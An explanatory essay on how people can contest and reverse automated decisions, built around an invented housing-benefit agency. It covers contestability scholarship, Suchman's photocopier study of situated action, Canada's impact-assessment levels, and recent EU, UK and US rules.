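# Contesting and reversing automated decisions in proportion to their consequences

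## What it means to contest and reverse an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone or materially shapes. Banks use such decisions to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, and social media platforms to take down posts. Some of these decisions are wrong. The affected person, who may never have used the software, can contest a decision already made by arguing that it is wrong and asking the organisation to change it. If they succeed, the organisation should reverse the decision, which means withdrawing it and restoring, as far as possible, the position the person would have been in without it.

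People contested officials' decisions long before computers made any, and many of the old channels (complaints desks, ombudsmen, tribunals, courts) carry over to automated decisions. But with software, one faulty data feed can produce the same error in hundreds of files before anyone complains, and the person complaining often cannot see what went into the decision. The stakes also vary widely. A thumbs-down button is enough for a bad film recommendation, but someone whose rent money has stopped needs a much stronger remedy quickly.

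### One decision, from record to rent

Take an agency that pays housing benefit. The agency is invented, and so are all its figures. Its software compares claimants' files with payroll and address data and proposes 10,000 stops of benefit a year, which officials then approve or reject. Of these proposals 8% are wrong, in that the household still qualifies. That makes 800 households. The benefit is 140 euros a week, and the agency takes twelve weeks to correct an error, so a household that loses its payment by mistake goes without 1,680 euros in the meantime. If officials approve every proposal and the agency eventually corrects all 800 mistakes, it withholds 1,344,000 euros a year from people entitled to the money, and about 185 of those households are waiting at any given moment. (A real agency would not know the 8%. It would know how many people objected and how many of them it agreed with,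 which is a different figure.)

In one example of a stopped payment, a payroll feed attaches another woman's wages to a tenant's file. The agency cannot directly observe whether the tenant still qualifies for payments, so a model uses the file to estimate the probability that she does not. The estimate is 0.83, above the agency's threshold of 0.70, so her name goes on a list of proposed stops. An official approves the list. The payment system skips her next transfer, and two weeks later she is behind on her rent.

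Someone could have questioned this decision at nearly every step. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, divide such a decision into the facts on file, the model's estimate and the threshold, any of which can be at fault. The wages may belong to someone else, or they may be hers but the model gives too much weight to one good month. If both the facts and the estimate are fine, the threshold may still be too low. At 0.70, the agency has accepted in advance that it will cut off some households that still qualify. How many such mistakes to tolerate is an ethical choice that a better model does not settle. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on the facts and the estimate, where a person can hold the agency to its own standards, and set aside disputes over the threshold or the benefit rules.

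The tenant can also question the official's approval. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) assumes full automation to keep the analysis simple, because when an official makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to know what the official did with the recommendation. An official can carelessly misuse a sound score or carefully correct for a bad one. The invented agency, like many real ones, leaves the final decision to an official. The tenant might also accept the stop itself and dispute only its date or how the agency carried it out.

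### Explanation, recourse, override and undo

Four other things sit close to contesting, and people regularly offer one of them in its place.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanation, which helps a person understand a decision, from contestability, which lets the person act on that understanding. A tenant who reads that "household income" was the main factor in her score has an explanation. She contests the decision when she sends in her payslips and asks for her money. Even an accurate explanation may not help her, because she cannot tell from "household income" that the figure came from another woman's file. Conversely, Huang and Grote point out that a measure of the model's uncertainty about a case does not, strictly speaking, explain the decision, but may help a person argue for a second look.

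Recourse is advice on what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. In Huang and Grote's example, an applicant is told that one more internship would get them to the interview stage. This advice assumes the first decision was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, so the two require different information. Age is useless as recourse because nobody can become three years younger, but a rejected applicant who learns that being three years younger would have changed the result may have an excellent ground for contesting it. If the tenant were offered only recourse, she would be told to earn less, even though she never earned the money. Computer scientists use "recourse" for advice of this kind, but lawyers use it to mean righting a wrong, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability*. Moreira and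 colleagues use it to mean disputing an outcome, which is close to the opposite of the computer scientists' sense.

An operator, meaning the employee or professional who works with a system, overrides it by refusing to follow its output. The affected person does not have to object first and may never hear of the override, as when an official strikes the tenant's name off the list before it affects her. Some writers also count this as contesting. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) applies the term to clinicians who work with software that supports medical decisions, and argues that contesting keeps professionals actively engaged with such systems. That is a good reason to let operators override a system, but an override gives patients or tenants no way to contest a decision themselves, and an operator can also use it to their disadvantage.

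Software undo restores an earlier state of a file or program. An official can set the tenant's status back to "active" with one click, but the tenant will still lack 1,680 euros and may owe her landlord a late fee. A reversal must also undo those consequences or, where it cannot, make up for them.

### The affected person, the operator and the agent's user

The person affected by a decision usually sees the least of how it was made, just a letter and perhaps a sentence of reasons. The operator sees the score and some of the file, but has other cases waiting and an employer to answer to. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), Sarra, a legal scholar at Padua, writes that where a system usually outperforms people, the operator can either confirm its output or explain to the organisation why such an efficient machine should be unreliable in this one case. Sarra expects the operator to confirm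 every time.

A newer position is the user who delegates work to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for the user, such as filling in forms, sending messages or moving files. This user chose the software and gave it instructions, and mostly wants to undo something it did, which raises separate problems. One person can be in two of these positions at once. Suppose the tenant's own agent had entered her monthly wage in the agency's box for weekly wages. She would have to correct the entry as a user and contest the stopped benefit as an affected person, since correcting the entry would not by itself restore the money.

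### From a right of appeal to "contestability by design"

The legal starting point for the current debate is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the organisation must offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision.

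Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued that these protections work only if the means of contesting decisions are required at each stage of a system's life, and called this "contestability by design". At a minimum, systems should be built to "allow users and third parties to effectively seek human intervention" (Almada, quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). Almada also wanted a representative sample of the people a system will affect to take part in designing it, so that some disputes never arise.

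Sarra identifies a problem in the legal text. If an official intervenes, the decision no longer rests solely on automation, so one could argue that the right to contest it has lapsed. But if the organisation answers a challenge with another automated procedure, the person has only received a second automated decision. Sarra resolves this by treating the three rights as a progression in which contesting comes last and includes the others. The term goes back to the Roman *litis contestatio*, the moment when the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for judgment. On this reading, a person who contests a decision has a right to be heard, to bring evidence and to receive a new decision from someone equidistant from the parties. An employee who re-runs the software and confirms the result has intervened but has not answered the challenge. This is one scholar's interpretation,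 though it explains why the drafters would have listed three rights instead of one.

Lyons and colleagues studied what people outside the academic debate meant by contestability. They analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned it in the Australian government's 2019 consultation on an AI ethics framework, which had contestability among its eight principles. Respondents disagreed on whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness or accountability. Most described the procedures that already exist for human decisions: notice and an explanation, a clear route to internal review, and then an ombudsman, regulator or court. Only a few considered building the process into the system. The sample leans towards universities and companies, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge, and includes few of the people most exposed to automated decisions.

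Contesting can begin when a person receives a decision letter, or as soon as someone proposes the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which came out of an expert workshop, covers both. It recommends that individuals receive notice they can understand and act on, and that the public receive notice before an agency decides to adopt the technology. It adds that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contesting, and that agencies should not use those for decisions about individuals. An appeals process cannot provide that last protection, because it starts after the agency has bought the system. But early debate cannot replace appeals either, because a tenants' panel that helped choose the data sources two years ago will not notice that one woman's wages have been recorded in another's file.

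### The framework of Alfrink and colleagues

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to combine both pictures in one scheme. It lists five features of the system and six practices for the organisations that build and run it. The examples on the right apply each element to the invented agency.

| Element | In the housing-benefit agency |
|---|---|
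| **Features** | |
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | An outside program also scores each proposed stop, and a disagreement sends the case to an official |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | The official can correct an entry or reject the proposal; the tenant can add context to the file |
| Explanations of system behaviour | The notice gives the record and the rule behind the stop, and why the agency thinks the rule a good one |
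| Human review and intervention requests | The tenant, or an adviser acting for her, asks someone with the power to change the decision to look again |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | A tenants' union can study error rates and documentation without having a case of its own |
| **Practices** | |
| Ex-ante safeguards | Before buying the software, the agency assesses likely harm and settles who may contest what |
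| Agonistic approaches to development (ones that treat disagreement as normal and useful) | Tenants and officials argue over which data to use while the choice is still open |
| Quality assurance during development | Developers test for bias and collect feedback before launch |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Staff look for patterns in the objections and correct the system |
| Risk mitigation | Officials learn what the score can and cannot tell them |
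| Third-party oversight | A regulator inspects the model, under confidentiality if need be |

The scheme came from a literature review. Alfrink and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for work from 2016 to 2021 on AI, contestability and design, followed citations to and from the papers they found, and kept the 19 sources that described something a designer could act on. They then grouped similar passages by theme, and these groups became the scheme's features and practices.

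This method identifies what scholars recommend but cannot establish whether it works. The framework's creators acknowledge that many of the 19 papers rest on no tested intervention and that they did not test the framework themselves. Support for its features is also uneven. By their count, 14 of the sources advocate human review requests and two advocate built-in safeguards. The framework also assumes that a person has time to intervene, which rules out systems such as self-driving cars. Alfrink's thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, includes later case studies in Amsterdam, one of them on fraud risk models, and reports that local government had difficulty putting the idea into practice.

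Huang and Grote object that "contestability" covers too much if it includes all this. They would keep the word for questions like whether the agency wronged this tenant, which she has to raise herself, with information a layperson can use. Whether an agency should use a model on a whole population is a separate question for experts with validation data, and the agency bears the burden of proof. Huang and Grote seem right about the word, since people could otherwise mistake a published accuracy report for an answer to the tenant's objection. The wider practices are still worth having, whatever they are called.

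### Reasons for it, and what it costs

The plainest reason to let people contest automated decisions is to correct errors. The tenant gets her money, and the agency may discover that its payroll feed is faulty, which helps people who never complained. There is also an argument from dignity, that a person facing a serious decision should be able to answer it even if the software is wrong only once in 10,000 cases. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) builds on the related American tradition of due process and argues for an individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems.

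The third common reason is legitimacy. People who get a hearing are supposed to see the process as fairer, even when they lose. This psychological claim needs evidence. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, observes that researchers know little about whether and how contestable features empower the people subject to decisions.

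Review takes time and money. If all 10,000 households objected, officials would read 12.5 files for every error they found. In submissions examined in Lyons and colleagues' study, a university group feared that a rush of objections would slow decision-making and leave people in hardship while they waited, and Adobe warned of the burden on small businesses. National Australia Bank added that a human reviewer may introduce bias and reach results that nobody can reproduce.

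Both claimants and organisations can abuse an appeals procedure. Claimants may object without grounds to gain time, and companies fear that people will use disclosed details to manipulate the system. Organisations may treat the procedure as an excuse for careless design. Alfrink and colleagues recognise this last risk in their own approach and respond with a duty to account for the choices that led to a dispute.

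Unequal use seems to be the hardest problem with appeals to design away. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that people with more money and know-how will appeal more often, that nothing ensures appeals target the machine's errors, and that the remaining errors may therefore pile up on disadvantaged groups. Survey evidence from social media is at least consistent with the worry that many people won't appeal. Of 519 users the researcher Myers West surveyed about content moderation, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those 245 said they did not know how to appeal or expected no reply. If half of the 800 wrongly stopped households also did not appeal, the twelve weeks would never begin for 400 of them, and the agency would have to find those errors itself.

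## Why a fixed procedure meets cases it did not foresee

Payroll feeds go wrong often enough that the housing-benefit agency could have planned for the tenant's case. But it could not have planned for every case, even with more rules. The best-known explanation comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied people struggling with a photocopier at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in the early 1980s. She argued that a plan alone never determines what someone should do on a particular occasion. People work that out in the circumstances, using the plan as one resource among others. She called this "situated action".

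### Plans, maps and navigators

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, begins with two navigators. A European charts a course before leaving and spends the voyage keeping to it. A navigator from Truk, an island group in the western Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and the sound of the water on the hull. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. AI researchers at the time assumed that people act like the European, forming a plan and carrying it out, so a machine that recognised the plan could respond sensibly. Suchman thought that all action, planned or not, is closer to the islander's, because even the European has to respond to winds that are not on his chart.

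She compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, and a plan is similarly useful to someone who can see the circumstances and fit the plan to them. On this view, the vagueness of plans is an advantage. An instruction to load "all of your originals" suits every copier user because each one knows how many pages "all" covers.

Suchman (2021) argues in *Talk with Machines, Redux* that carrying out a plan takes abilities that the plan does not and cannot spell out, even when everything goes as expected. For example, an official who correctly stops a benefit has also had to judge that this address and these people are the "household" the rule refers to, and nobody notices that judgement until it goes wrong. Suchman rejects the common reading of her work, that plans sometimes fail and people then improvise.

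### The photocopier study

Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that her study began after customers complained that a large new Xerox copier was "too complicated", though Xerox had advertised that users only had to press the green button. She persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. They had trouble too, and since they were scientists and engineers, the explanation was that they did not know this machine, not that they lacked technical skill.

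Meanwhile, other colleagues built a computerised help system for the copier, and she made it the subject of her thesis. The user first answered on-screen questions about whether the document was bound, whether to copy both sides and how many copies to make. The system used the answers to select a plan, which it presented as a series of displays. Each set of instructions ended with an action that a sensor could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensor detected the action, the system showed the next display.

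The program worked backward from the last step instead of following a simple list. It checked whether the conditions for that step held and, if one was missing, went back to the earlier step that would supply it. When two users restarted a job with their book already on the glass and the cover closed, it skipped the instructions for placing the book and went straight to the Start button.

Suchman videotaped people using this help system for the first time. She gave them tasks that had caused trouble for new users elsewhere and then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because partners tell each other what they think is going on, and the researcher can hear it. Her close study of novices at one machine can show how a breakdown happens but not how often.

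Lucy Suchman divided her transcripts of people using a photocopier into four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine could not register. The second held the few actions that changed the machine's state, the third what the machine showed the users, and the fourth the designer's reasons for showing it. Anyone watching the tape could follow what the users wanted from the first column, but the program received only the actions in the second.

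### The garden path and the false alarm

Suchman used the term "garden path" for cases where the user makes a mistake and everything still looks fine. In one example, two people wanted four copies of a loose document several pages long. Earlier copiers took pages one at a time, but the copier they were using took the whole stack.

| Users' words and actions outside the sensors' reach | What the sensors registered | What the screen showed | What the design assumed |
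|---|---|---|---|
| They expect to copy page by page, and load only page one | A document in the feeder | Press Start for four copies | The users have loaded every page |
| One asks whether it made four of the first page | A press of Start | Copies made; remove the originals | The job is complete |
| She takes out page one and holds page two ready | An empty feeder | Remove the copies | The users have collected their originals |
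| She puts in page two, ready for the next run | A document in the feeder | Remove the originals | The users have left an original behind |

Because she had just moved an original, she took even the last instruction as confirmation that she was right. She then waited for copies of page two, but nothing happened, because the program would not continue until the feeder was empty. The mistake had occurred several steps earlier, when everything on the screen suggested she was right.

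A false alarm is the opposite case, in which the user has done nothing wrong but sees signs of an error. Two users asked for five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose pages, so the first step was to make one loose master copy. An opening display had explained this, evidently without success. The users saw a single copy come out, concluded that the machine had misunderstood them, and asked each other what to do. The screen correctly showed the next step in making the master copy, but this did not answer their question, and they began trying to fix a procedure that was working.

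### How people repair a misunderstanding

A person standing beside the copier would have cleared up either problem in seconds. Suchman drew here on conversation analysis, the detailed study of recorded talk, which finds that people handle misunderstandings more by continually catching and fixing them than by avoiding them. In one of her examples, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations, and the patient answers that her feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. She doesn't realize she has misunderstood, but the doctor can tell from her answer that she doesn't know the word, explains it, and gets a proper reply.

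Listeners can also flag trouble. When a man counting aloud says "eleven" after "six", the woman listening only has to repeat "eleven?" for him to know that he made a mistake and where. If the listener still does not follow, the speaker usually tries different words.

None of this was possible at the copier, yet users interpreted the screen as if they were in a conversation. They assumed that a new instruction meant they had done the last thing correctly, and that silence meant they had not finished. A repeated instruction was harder to interpret. Several pairs, told to close the "document cover", closed the whole lid that contained it, which returned the machine to an earlier state and brought back the instruction to open the lid. Some took this for the next step. Others read the list aloud, protesting at each item, "We did that." The program could register only actions, so some users repeated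 the same steps until one of them looked again and found the right cover.

### Would a better plan have been enough?

The strongest objection came from the cognitive scientists Vera and Simon (1993), who argued in *Situated Action* that Suchman had misrepresented planning. Most plans, they wrote, are strategies in which each action depends on current information about the situation, rather than fixed sequences. Suchman had suggested that a canoeist plans a route through rapids, then abandons the plan and relies on skill once in the water. Vera and Simon replied that a good plan for rapids includes ways to recover from going off course, and that anyone likely to abandon the plan should not attempt the run. In their view, planning matters most where mistakes are hard to recover from.

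Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. In the 2007 edition of her book, she left the original argument unaltered and still held that prescriptions presuppose actions they cannot fully specify. Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, answered the same objection by distinguishing kinds of representation that the word "symbol" is used for. Representations in a computer model are stored descriptions that a human interpreter created, whereas those in a brain are not fixed or written in any code.

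Vera and Simon have a point about plans. An agency that decides in advance what to do when payroll data look odd will treat people better than one that leaves it to chance, and it should plan most carefully for the decisions it cannot easily undo. But the copier's program was already a modest strategy of the kind they describe, since each instruction depended on the current state of the machine. It failed when the fact that mattered, such as more pages on the table, was not part of that state. Suchman acknowledges in a footnote that one could add a check for a single sheet in the feeder, and that some versions of the problem would be easier to test for than others. Even so, each check works only if a designer has thought of the case and a sensor can detect it.

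### A benefits decision as translation

A photocopier and a benefits procedure can fail in the same way, because each receives a few details of a situation and proceeds as if they were the whole. The analogy is loose in other respects. The copier's users and designers all wanted copies, whereas an agency may save money by not paying. A failed copy wastes paper, while a wrong benefits decision can deprive someone of money they are owed. Some facts are also left off a benefits form on purpose, because the legislature decided that they should not count.

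In an automated decision this happens in two directions. On the way in, a person or a program translates someone's circumstances into the system's fields. Suppose a claimant's son lives with her half the week, and the form asks how many children live at the address and accepts only whole numbers. Entering either one or zero leaves something out, though neither is a typing error. For the tenant whose benefit stopped, the translation was a payroll match. "Wages on this file" could mean that she had earned the money or that another woman had, much as "a document in the feeder" could mean one page or ten. Each later step then looked like confirmation that the tenant had earned it, a garden path that ended only when her rent went unpaid.

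The organisation decides what consequences follow from an output. A score of 0.83 could have led to a phone call instead of a skipped payment, but the agency decided that a high score, once approved, should stop the whole benefit. People may also contest payments that are correct. For example, a new claimant who receives half the usual amount because the claim began mid-month may reasonably think the agency has made a mistake.

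People also learn to change their answers to get a system to do what they need. Two of Suchman's users had already made their loose master copy, but the screen kept returning them to the instructions for a bound book because they had described the job that way. They tried opening and closing the lid so that the step would register as done. Finally they went back to the question "Is it bound?" and changed the answer to no. This was sensible at the copier, but a benefits claimant who picks the nearest available answer to get past a screen may leave an inaccurate statement on file, which an official may later treat as a false declaration.

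### Discretion does not disappear

Human officials have always dealt with cases that the rules did not foresee. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called police officers, social workers, teachers and others in such posts "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that policy is really what they do when they apply general rules to particular people. Alkhatib and Bernstein extended the idea to "street-level algorithms", and pointed out that an official can reflect on an unusual case while deciding it, whereas an algorithm applies a boundary that its training data or criteria fixed beforehand. Developers can correct the algorithm only after it has made a wrong decision about someone.

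Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory covers systems that decide alone. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that in most real systems discretion remains and is concentrated wherever the rules leave something uncertain. They take this idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly in which rules governed nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Because only the maintenance workers could fix the machines, they gained a great deal of unofficial power.

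They reread three published case studies in this light. In American criminal courts, it was unclear what a risk score meant as evidence, and judges ignored, manipulated or openly criticised the scores. On crowdwork platforms, where software checks the quality of small online jobs, workers used private channels to trade tips about which answers would pass. The third case, the most instructive for benefits, is Los Angeles, which used a standard survey and a ranking algorithm to match homeless people with housing, partly to make allocation impartial. Although the ranking was automatic, the staff who entered the answers influenced who got a home. Staff at different agencies recorded answers differently, and judged the same applicants differently depending on the applicants' attitude and on their own ideas of how the system should work.

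These examples are reinterpretations of other researchers' fieldwork, chosen to illustrate a theory, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. They do suggest that the official who approves a list of proposed stops may have less influence on the result than whoever filled in the form months earlier. When a decision seems wrong, a review that re-examines only the score will miss the judgement of the person who filled in the form.

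### Do fixed categories discipline the people who use them?

In a later dispute with the computer scientist Terry Winograd, Suchman came close to saying that organisations should rely less on fixed categories. Winograd and Fernando Flores had warned, in a 1986 book that Vera and Simon quote, that programmers who divide a situation into alternatives impose their own prior understanding on it. Yet Winograd and Flores's ideas also led to the Coordinator, an office messaging program in which people labelled each message as a request, a promise and so on. In "Do Categories Have Politics?" (1994), Suchman argued that making workers declare their intentions in a set vocabulary brings an agenda of discipline and control. Winograd replied that large organisations need explicit shared categories to coordinate at all, rather as they need standard bookkeeping, and that such categories suit some settings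 better than others.

Winograd's point applies strongly to benefits decisions. Fixed fields help thousands of officials treat similar claims alike, and they let a claimant show that hers was treated differently. Without them, her claim would depend on the mood of the official who read it. But Suchman's worry is also stronger here than in an office, because a person who needs rent money cannot decline to use the form. So an agency has good reason to keep its categories, provided that people can tell it when none of them fits.

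### What the procedure needs

The procedure should show people the situation it has recorded in enough detail for them to spot a mistake. The message "The copies have been made" was true whether the users had one page or ten, but "Four copies of a one-page document" would have exposed the error at once. Similarly, a message that names the employer and the month lets the tenant see that the wages are not hers.

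It also needs a place for facts that have no field. Free text on the claim or an appeal form helps only if it can change what happens next. If nobody reads a comment before the payment run, the claimant is in the same position as the copier's users who told the screen that they had already done that. At a minimum, an entry such as "my son is here half the week" should delay the automatic step until someone has considered it.

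People should be able to correct a misunderstanding when it arises, because it gets harder to trace with every step built on it. If the agency had asked the tenant about the wages before stopping her payment, one sentence from her might have settled the matter. Two weeks later the agency would have to trace the faulty record, restore the payment and deal with the rent arrears. No agency can pause for questions at every step, so it should pause just before the steps that do the most harm. Vera and Simon similarly advise planning hardest where recovery is difficult.

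Finally, someone needs the discretion to act on what the person says, for instance by marking the wages as another woman's and continuing to pay the benefit while a colleague checks. The Los Angeles case shows that when nobody acknowledges this discretion, staff can use it to reward the applicants they like. If officials record when and why they depart from the standard reading of a case, supervisors can compare offices, and an affected person can contest a specific decision and the reasons given for it.

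### Does conversational AI narrow the gap?

Suchman wrote in 2021 that her argument still held and that there had been notably little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and her assessment of progress now looks dated. A tenant can type "those aren't my wages" in her own words to a current chatbot, which can restate the complaint, ask which employer she means, and explain a term she has misunderstood, much as the doctor did with "palpitations". The copier could do none of this, so the gap has narrowed a great deal where the obstacle was language.

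Besides its limits with language, the copier lacked evidence about the users' situation. A chatbot, too, has only what people type or upload and whatever records the agency connects to it. If the payroll feed is the only source it can consult, it may give a clear explanation based on the wrong wages. Even a chatbot that understands the tenant correctly cannot restore her benefit unless the agency has given it, or an official behind it, the power to change her file.

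Fluent answers may also make it easier for a misunderstanding to go unnoticed. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students still found coherent advice in the answers, and explained contradictions by supposing that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. A tenant who reads "Thank you, I've noted that" will naturally believe that the agency has corrected her file.

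Joseph Weizenbaum designed his 1960s chatbot, ELIZA, largely to conceal its lack of understanding. He concluded that an effective system would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them. For a benefits chatbot, that means showing a tenant her wage entry before and after she tries to correct it, and telling her plainly if the entry has not changed and which official can change it.

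## Grade each decision by its consequence and set how much checking it gets

An agency that cannot pause before every step needs to know which steps could do the most harm. To find out, it can list its automated decisions and give each one a consequence grade based on how much harm an error would do, how long the harm would last and whether anyone could undo it. The grade determines how carefully the agency checks the decision and how people can contest it. Canada's federal government has required something similar from its departments since 2020.

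### List decisions, not software

The housing-benefit agency should list each automated decision on its own line, rather than each software product, because errors in different decisions do different damage. Its "case management system", for example, sends reminders about missing documents, calculates weekly amounts, matches claims against payroll data, proposes stopping payments and picks files for fraud investigation. Each line should record whom the decision is about, which data it uses, what happens if nobody steps in, and who can undo it.

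Steps before the final decision belong on the list too. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system partly automates a decision if it scores a claimant, matches records from several sources or summarises a file for the official who decides. The tenant's payroll match would count. The guide leaves out systems that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, or do sums with published prices. An organisation should list those as well, because an age rule applied to a wrong birth date can also turn away an adult.

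Existing paperwork is a good place to start. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the first version of the federal register of AI systems drew on impact assessments, freedom-of-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and inventories of services and personal data. Officials will probably also know of a few undocumented systems, such as a spreadsheet used to choose whose file is handled each week.

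Favourable and unfavourable results should also be graded separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* examined a model that picks out routine applications for youth work permits and automates only the finding that an applicant is eligible. A wrongly approved applicant has nothing to contest, whereas a wrongly refused one could lose a year abroad.

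### Five questions about an error

For each line, someone has to imagine the decision going wrong and work out what would happen to the person. Canadian departments do this with a questionnaire, whose current questions appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They rate severity separately for rights, dignity, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They also choose among four answers on duration, from brief to perpetual, and four on reversibility, from reversible to irreversible. The duration and reversibility answers should describe the person's life rather than the file, since an eviction may affect the tenant for years.

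The number of people affected is harder to use well. The Canadian questionnaire measures it as a share of clients, so a system that handles 20% of three million claimants falls in the lowest band even though it covers 600,000 people, while one that handles all 200 applicants for a small grant falls in the highest. A plain count would be more useful. The agency should keep it apart from the other answers, because an eviction is just as serious for the person evicted when few others are affected. The agency can then use the count to decide how much to spend on testing the whole system, and the other answers to decide what protection each person needs.

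The last factor is the person's ability to absorb an error. Going without 1,680 euros for twelve weeks is a nuisance for a household with savings but may be a disaster for one without. The closest Canadian question is whether some groups of clients will suffer the most serious effects. An agency rarely knows how much a household has saved, but it knows that people receive housing benefit because their income is low, so it should assume that they cannot cover a missed rent payment.

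### Canada's four levels

The answers produce a score that determines which of four impact levels applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a version with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total. The percentage of those points that the department scores determines the level, and the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for that level.

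| Level and score | Typical effects | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | Software may decide alone | Programme's assistant deputy minister (2024 draft; none in 2023) |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | As for Level I |
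| III (51–75%) | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person decides | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (76–100%) | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board |

The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The consultation draft for that amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the 2023 version's requirements for expert review and a human final decision. It also proposed letting people override the software at Levels I and II and extending public notice to Level I.

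The right to challenge a decision is the same at every level. Departments must always tell people how they can do so, and the draft added that the options should be timely, effective and easy to access. An organisation that wants a stronger route for more serious decisions has to design one itself.

Reversibility is part of every level's definition, but it adds little to the score. In a published assessment from an older version of the tool, the answer "reversible" earned one point. If the four answers run from one point to four, a fully reversible decision and an irreversible one differ by only three points out of 169. Questions about data carry more points in total (55) than questions about impact (52). A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. Real systems pick up points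 in other areas, so this exact case is unlikely, but it shows that a system with grave effects can still get a low score.

A department can also lower its risk score with good safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. A system with 90 risk points is at 53%, in Level III. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and falls to Level II, so the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. The safeguards may well make errors rarer, but they don't make an error any easier for the applicant to bear. The scoring may change again, because the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress, the World Privacy Forum (2024) reported.

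When setting up a way to object, it seems better to grade each decision by its worst answer on severity, duration or reversibility, and to raise the grade by one if the people affected cannot absorb an error. This method is cruder than asking 65 questions, but it prevents a tidy data source from offsetting an irreversible harm in the grade.

### Which decisions the law covers

Legal definitions set a minimum for the list. Most impose full duties on the decisions they cover and none on the rest, but they cover different decisions. The GDPR's Article 22 is narrow because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has read it somewhat more broadly, in rulings that Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) traces. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender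 drew strongly on it.

Colorado's new law reaches further into decisions that people nominally make. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), software only has to "materially influence" a decision in one of the listed fields to be covered. The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, assessing people's creditworthiness. EU legislators amended the Act in June 2026; Parliament voted on the 16th and the Council on the 29th, according to Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the resulting delay largely to slow work on technical standards, and reminds employers that Article 22 applies in the meantime.

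| Law | Decisions it covers | Date and status | The tenant's stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since May 2018; the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 | Inside if the official's approval is a formality |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; in force since February 2026 | Inside on the same condition |
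| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services that software materially influences | Signed 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act; duties start on 1 January 2027 | In a listed field, even with an official's approval |
| California's automated-decision rules | Decisions on finance, housing, education, employment or health care where software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement | In effect since January 2026; businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 | Outside, because the rules bind businesses and not agencies |
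| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness and eligibility for essential public benefits | Amended June 2026; duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027 | Inside, though most duties concern the system and not the single case |

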